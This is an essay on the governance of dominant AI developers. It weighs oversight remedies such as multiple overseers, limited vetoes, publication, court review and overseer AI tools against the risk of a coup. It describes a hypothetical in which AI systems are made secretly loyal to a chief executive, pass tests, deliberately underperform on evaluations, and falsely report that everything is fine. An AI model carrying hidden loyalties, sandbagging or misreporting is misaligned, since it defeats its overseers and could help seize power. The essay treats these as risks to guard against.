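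Their most worrying example for outside oversight starts with something like the research model. A chief executive replaces most of the company's researchers with AI systems that follow his orders. He tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation does the same to its successor. The company eventually sells these systems to the armed forces, where they pass every security test and then take part in a coup. He would not need to corrupt a whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when nobody else intervened.

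Overseers might miss the hidden loyalty because they may not have enough access to the model's internals and training data, or because their own AI tools may be weaker than the developer's. The model could also do badly on tests on purpose. According to the April 2025 report, it would have been very hard at that time to plant such a loyalty in a prominent model without anyone noticing, because people would have had to do a lot of technical work. That protection weakens as models take over this work.

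The scenario is speculative. It depends on AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design and strategy, and on governments giving such systems important jobs. Forethought also expect detection methods to improve. They claim only that the people looking for hidden loyalties may be working with worse tools, not that such loyalties must be harder to find than to create.

Officials could follow a similar path. In another of the scenarios, a head of state moves all advanced AI development into a new agency, citing national security, and keeps the best systems for himself. He uses them to win elections, watch opponents and find weaknesses in the constitution. An overseer with the power to direct a dominant developer would already have much of what this plan requires.

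A single national project would make it harder to tell the two dangers apart. It would have close ties to the government and, as Forethought pointed out in an earlier note, would also gain access to the state's other resources. The developer and the overseer would then have merged, so power would not move from one to the other, and nobody outside would have comparable knowledge.

Giving the overseer of a dominant developer more power makes it more likely to notice a plot by executives, but also more able to help officials with one. The proposed remedies are therefore mostly attempts to strengthen overseers without giving any one person control of them.

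### Dividing the power to block

One remedy is to have several overseers, though how well this protects against abuse depends on how many must agree to block a model. Suppose each overseer has a 60% chance of recognising a dangerous model, and a 10% chance of having leaders who would block a safe one to extract favours. If the overseers are independent, the results are as follows.

| Who can block a model | Dangerous model blocked | Safe model blocked for favours |
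|---|---|---|
| A single overseer | 60% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 94% | 27% |
| Any two of three | 65% | 3% |
| All three together | 22% | 0.1% |

Requiring two of the three to agree does better than a single overseer on both counts.

These figures assume that the overseers are independent. Under the White House framework, according to Axios, several officials take part in each review, but all of them work for the same president. If he can tell them how to vote, the first row applies whatever the voting rule is. Forethought therefore want a centralised project to answer to legislative committees and courts as well as the executive, and ideally to allied countries. They would also give information about the leading models to legislators from every major party, so that a president's opponents would see the evidence too.

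Dividing oversight among several bodies helps as long as different parties or institutions disagree enough to expose each other's abuses. If one party controls the presidency, the legislature and the appointment of judges, three overseers may act as one. Allied governments are more independent, but a dominant developer's home country has little reason to give them a veto.

### A veto without conditions

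Another remedy is to let the overseer block a model but not bargain over it. A law could list the only grounds for blocking a model and forbid officials from attaching any other condition. It could also make every block expire after a few weeks unless officials justify it again. The Center for American Progress suggests a temporary power to restrict models, which Congress could override.

The people who buy AI should probably not also license it. Hegseth negotiated with Anthropic as a customer, but he could also declare the company a security risk. A licensing agency with no interest in military contracts would have had less reason to care about Anthropic's terms. Even separate departments would not be enough if both took orders from the same president.

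This remedy depends on legislators being able to describe the dangers in advance. They can specify a fairly good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon, but would find it much harder to define when a model should be allowed to write the code that trains its successor. If the law's only standard is "unacceptable risk", officials can refuse almost anything and drop the objection once the company agrees to something else. A law that lists exact tests may not cover new dangers.

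A ban on conditions would also force an overseer that finds one weak safeguard to reject the whole model, when asking the company to fix the safeguard would be more sensible. A better rule might let officials set conditions that address the stated danger but require them to put those conditions in writing, so that a court or legislature can see what they asked for.

### Publishing the rules and decisions

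Publication would take little effort and would answer many of the complaints about the June events. If the government had to name its trusted partners, it could not secretly favour one party's committee. A company could also compare its treatment with that of its rivals.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four government offices on 1 September to obtain the framework under freedom of information law. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, says the group also wants to know which companies are taking part and what legal authority the government relies on. Disclosing this information would not obviously help a hacker.

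Secrecy is easier to justify for the tests themselves. A developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to fail them, and a list of unsolved security problems would be useful to criminals. But the government can publish its rules, its decisions and the names of the officials responsible while keeping the test questions classified. Where it must withhold its reasons from the public, it could show them to a few legislators from each party.

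Publication works only if somebody acts on what they read. Posner and Vermeule argued that public opinion restrains presidents, and it might work here too if the abuse is easy to understand. Voters would see the problem with giving one party early access to a model, but would find it harder to judge whether a cybersecurity threshold was reasonable or aimed at a particular company.

### Review by judges

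Judges can order an overseer to stop without running the developer themselves. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system for model weights should include free-speech protections, whether or not weights count as speech. In American law, such protections usually require clear standards, a quick decision, and a justification from the government for any refusal.

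The Pentagon cases show that courts can restrain officials, but that this can take months. The main ruling in California came six months after Trump's order, and the one in Washington almost seven. AI developers replace their products every few months, so a victory that late may be worth much less.

Slow courts also let officials demand more. Suppose the company whose permission is worth $1 billion has a 60% chance of winning in court. If the permission loses half its value before the court rules, suing is worth 0.6 × $500 million, or $300 million, before legal costs, so the company would accept any demand that costs less than $700 million. If the court could decide within days, suing would be worth $600 million and officials could extract no more than $400 million. A fast court restrains officials even when nobody sues, because they know how much a company would accept.

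Judges also have to be willing to question claims about national security. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the Washington majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading of the law, when Congress's own words described a different kind of threat. But judges have a reason to be cautious, since a mistake in wartime could cost lives and they know less about the technology than either side does. (The surveillance court had the same difficulty with the NSA.)

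A bigger limitation of judicial review is that somebody has to sue. A company will sue when officials treat it unfairly. But when officials and the company's leaders agree to misuse the technology, neither has a reason to go to court, and other people may not know enough to bring a case. Judicial review therefore protects a developer from its overseer better than it protects the public from the two acting together.

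### Equally capable AI for the overseer

Forethought wants auditors to have AI research tools as good as the developer's, so that insiders can't create a hidden loyalty that outsiders have no chance of finding. An overseer could then have thousands of copies of a model read training data and code, which no group of human inspectors could get through in time. This would help with both the information gap and the shortage of experts.

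An overseer that wants AI as capable as a dominant developer's models has to get it from that developer. If those models are secretly loyal to the chief executive, the overseer's copies may be too, and they would then report that everything is fine. When several companies are close to the frontier, an overseer can use one company's model to check another's. With a single leader, it would have to rely on weaker models it trusts, or first establish by other means that the leader's model is honest. Weaker models might still manage simpler jobs, such as checking that every large training run appears in the company's records.

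The overseer would also need enough computing power to run these systems and enough security to prevent their theft. Thieves could steal a copy of the model from a badly defended government office, even if the developer protected its own copy well.

Giving the overseer strong AI is also dangerous in itself. An agency with the best model for finding hidden loyalties may also have the best model for planting them, or for hacking its political opponents. Forethought thinks the risk of a coup is highest when only one actor has a dangerous capability, and recommends giving it to several trusted groups that watch how the others use it. It would not share military capabilities widely, but would have several government bodies supervise them. Each extra copy also raises the risk of theft, which limits how many groups can have one.

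### One boss is easier to command

These remedies all apply to the overseer, but the developer's structure also matters. If a company has unified command, an official who wants to misuse the company has to persuade or frighten only one person. Hegseth made his demand at a single meeting with Amodei and a few colleagues. Amodei refused, but another chief executive might have agreed, and under unified command nobody else could have stopped him.

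Internal pluralism would make this harder. If the directors, the security staff and a safety board could each refuse, an official would have to win over all of them, and somebody would probably tell the press. Forethought therefore wants AI projects to have strong, independent boards, and wants employees to keep some influence even after AI could replace them. It also proposes writing vetoes into contracts between companies and governments, so that each could refuse especially dangerous uses. Anthropic had a modest version of such a contract. The contract could not stop the government from punishing the company, but it forced officials to make their demand openly, and a court later examined their response to the refusal.

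Internal bodies protect a company from its overseer only if the overseer does not control who sits on them. An official who controls appointments, as the president would in Hastings-Woodhouse's project, could replace people who refused to comply.
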